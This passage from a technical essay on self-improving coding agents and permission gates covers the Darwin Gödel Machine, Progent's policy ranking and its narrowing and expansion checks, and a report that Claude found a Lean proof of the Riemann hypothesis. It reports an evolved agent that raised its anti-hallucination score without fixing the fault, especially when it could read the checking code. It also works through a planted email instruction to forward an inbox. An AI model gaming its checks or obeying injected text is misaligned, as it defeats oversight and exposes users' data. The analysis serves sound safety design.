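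To prove that such an agent will leave itself alone, they have to assume that it never falls into traps of this kind, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable. Later in the paper, they try to replace it with more realistic assumptions. The probabilistic approach avoids Löb's theorem, but it gives up certainty and so far depends on assumptions about the agent's good judgement. It also shows only that the agent would keep its objective, which is no help if the objective was wrong from the start.

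### Test scores in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof and tested each rewrite instead. Their Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small program with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model itself never changes. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
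2. The parent studies logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, where the original had solved 20.0%. The best agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and choose among them. The gains carried over to other models and tests:

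| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model used during evolution | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, a test in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

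The system found useful changes that no one could have proved useful beforehand. Two variants did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The models are now old, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so the absolute scores matter less than the comparison with these variants.

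Selecting agents by score also inflates the best agent's score. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but only 30.7% on the full test. Some of its apparent gain came from luck or from fitting those 50 tasks well.

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, so a stricter rule that accepted only rewrites with immediate improvements would probably have blocked that agent. The Gödel machine avoids this problem in theory because its target theorem compares whole futures. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that approximates this comparison by scoring an agent's whole line of descendants.

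The clearest failure came when Zhang, Hu and colleagues changed the system's objective to reducing fabricated tool output. Their agents sometimes wrote out a tool's supposed output, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running the tool. The researchers added hidden markers to real tool calls, so that a marker in the model's own text would expose an imitation, and scored each agent from 0 to 2. In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 and another 2.0. But the researchers also report an agent that raised the measured score without fixing the problem. This happened more often when agents could see the checking code.

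An agent that can read its test can more easily find the nearest unblocked strategy, and one that can edit the test hardly needs to search. In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system managed the archive or chose parents. The researchers also ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, and found no harmful behaviour. They suggest that a future system might keep an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. By contrast, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

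### What longer proofs can settle

Machines have meanwhile become much better at finding proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. After several independent checks, the communities that maintain the Lean language and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

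This weakens the objection that a self-improving machine could never find the long proofs it needs, especially for rewrites with a precise specification, such as a faster sorting routine that must return the same results as the old one. A machine could now plausibly prove such rewrites correct on a scale that was not feasible in 2003.

The other objections remain. The Riemann hypothesis has an exact statement, but nobody has an exact statement of "this tool will make the agent more useful to customers", or axioms about customers from which to prove it. Some true statements still have no proof, however good the search. The Löbian obstacle limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and a more powerful searcher is subject to the same limit. Lean's users trust its checker because people designed and examined it, as in the fixed-checker arrangement described above.

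### Who may change the rules

Operators of ordinary gates decide who may make a change, record it, and check whether it permits anything new. They seldom try to prove that the change is beneficial.

An agent's permissions tend to grow when nobody clearly owns them. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in financial services that they call authority creep. A company introduces an agent to advise staff, then gradually relaxes its confirmation requirements and raises its limits. The agent ends up with the powers of a high-risk system but the oversight of a cautious pilot project. The product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy, and when somebody challenges a decision, none of them can establish who authorized the action.

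*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an organization, an agent's developers and its users each set standing rules, and can rank these policies by authority. The gate checks the highest-ranking policy first. If that policy expressly allows or forbids a call, that decision is final; otherwise the gate checks the next one down. The policy that a model writes for the current task comes last, so it cannot lift an organization's ban.

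Shi and colleagues also state that a task policy can never allow more than the standing policy allows by itself, but under their own procedure this holds only for calls that the standing policy expressly forbids. Default deny blocks a tool that the standing policy doesn't mention, but a task policy can still permit it. An organization that wants a firm limit therefore has to write an express prohibition. A task policy also can't withdraw an express permission in the standing policy, even for a sensitive task.

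### Recording which rules were in force

Rules can change between a decision and its review. If a bank raises a daily cap from 1,000 to 2,000 on Tuesday, an auditor who reads the current file on Friday will think that a payment blocked on Monday should have gone through. The hash that AgenticRei stores with each decision prevents this mistake only if the bank also keeps the old rule files, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

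The hash also doesn't show who changed the cap or who approved the change, which the teams in the authority-creep example couldn't establish. The operator needs a separate history of edits to record this. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such a history for its agents. It links each version to its parent and to the exact changes in its code, so researchers can trace a fault and go back to an earlier version.

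The log also needs protection. AgenticRei's log is append-only but not tamper-evident, so someone who got around the append-only restriction could alter an entry without leaving a trace.

### Narrowing and expansion

In the third version of their paper, Shi and colleagues sort policy updates automatically. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a *narrowing* of P if

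A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an *expansion* if it allows any call that P does not. Narrowings take effect at once, and expansions need approval. An update that replaces one permitted recipient with another counts as an expansion, although the number of permitted recipients stays the same.

The sets may be infinite, so the gate can't compare them call by call. Instead, it uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula or shows that none exist. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that P′ would accept and P would reject. If no such arguments exist for any tool, the update is a narrowing.

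In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. A language model then proposes an update whenever the agent learns something relevant:

| What the agent reads | Proposed update | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | allow reading email, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | expansion |
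| the user's Slack name | allow Slack posts only to that name | narrowing |
| an email with a planted instruction to forward the inbox | allow sending email | expansion |

The solver treats Alice's request and the attacker's alike, because both add permissions based on an email. The approver, which may be a person, a list of trusted tools or a fixed setting, has to tell them apart. The solver guarantees only that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model that writes the updates.

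The test results are weaker evidence for this guarantee than they seem. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, but the approver in that test accepted every expansion, so the guarantee never stopped anything. The first policy alone, without updates, cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from a policy the model wrote before it had read anything an attacker could tamper with. The rate was somewhat lower than 1.0% when the approver refused all expansions, and zero when a person reviewed every policy.

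Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that people would have few to approve. But the share of tasks that interrupt the user could be higher than the share of updates. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve the wrong expansion. The "OK-button machines" described earlier make this likely where requests are frequent.

Removing a permission can't let a new attack through, but it can stop legitimate work, so applying every narrowing automatically is also risky. If an update removed the tool that looks up a customer's identity, and other rules required authentication first, the agent could no longer help anyone. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service could try to cause such an update. Operators could reduce the risk by running NOMOS's deadlock checks on narrowings as well as on new rules.

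Comparing policies also becomes harder when rules depend on an agent's history. Each of Progent's rules applies to one call at a time, so a solver can still compare its policies. For policies with two unrestricted counters, no program can classify every update. Such a program would have to classify the update that replaces a policy with "allow everything". That update is an expansion exactly when the old policy can block something, and Ray proved that no program can always determine whether a policy can.

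Permissions can grow without any change to the rules. If a rule allows payments to known recipients, each recipient added to the list expands what the system may do, but the rule file stays the same. An operator who wants approval for every expansion also has to require it for changes to the parts of the fact store that the permissions rely on.
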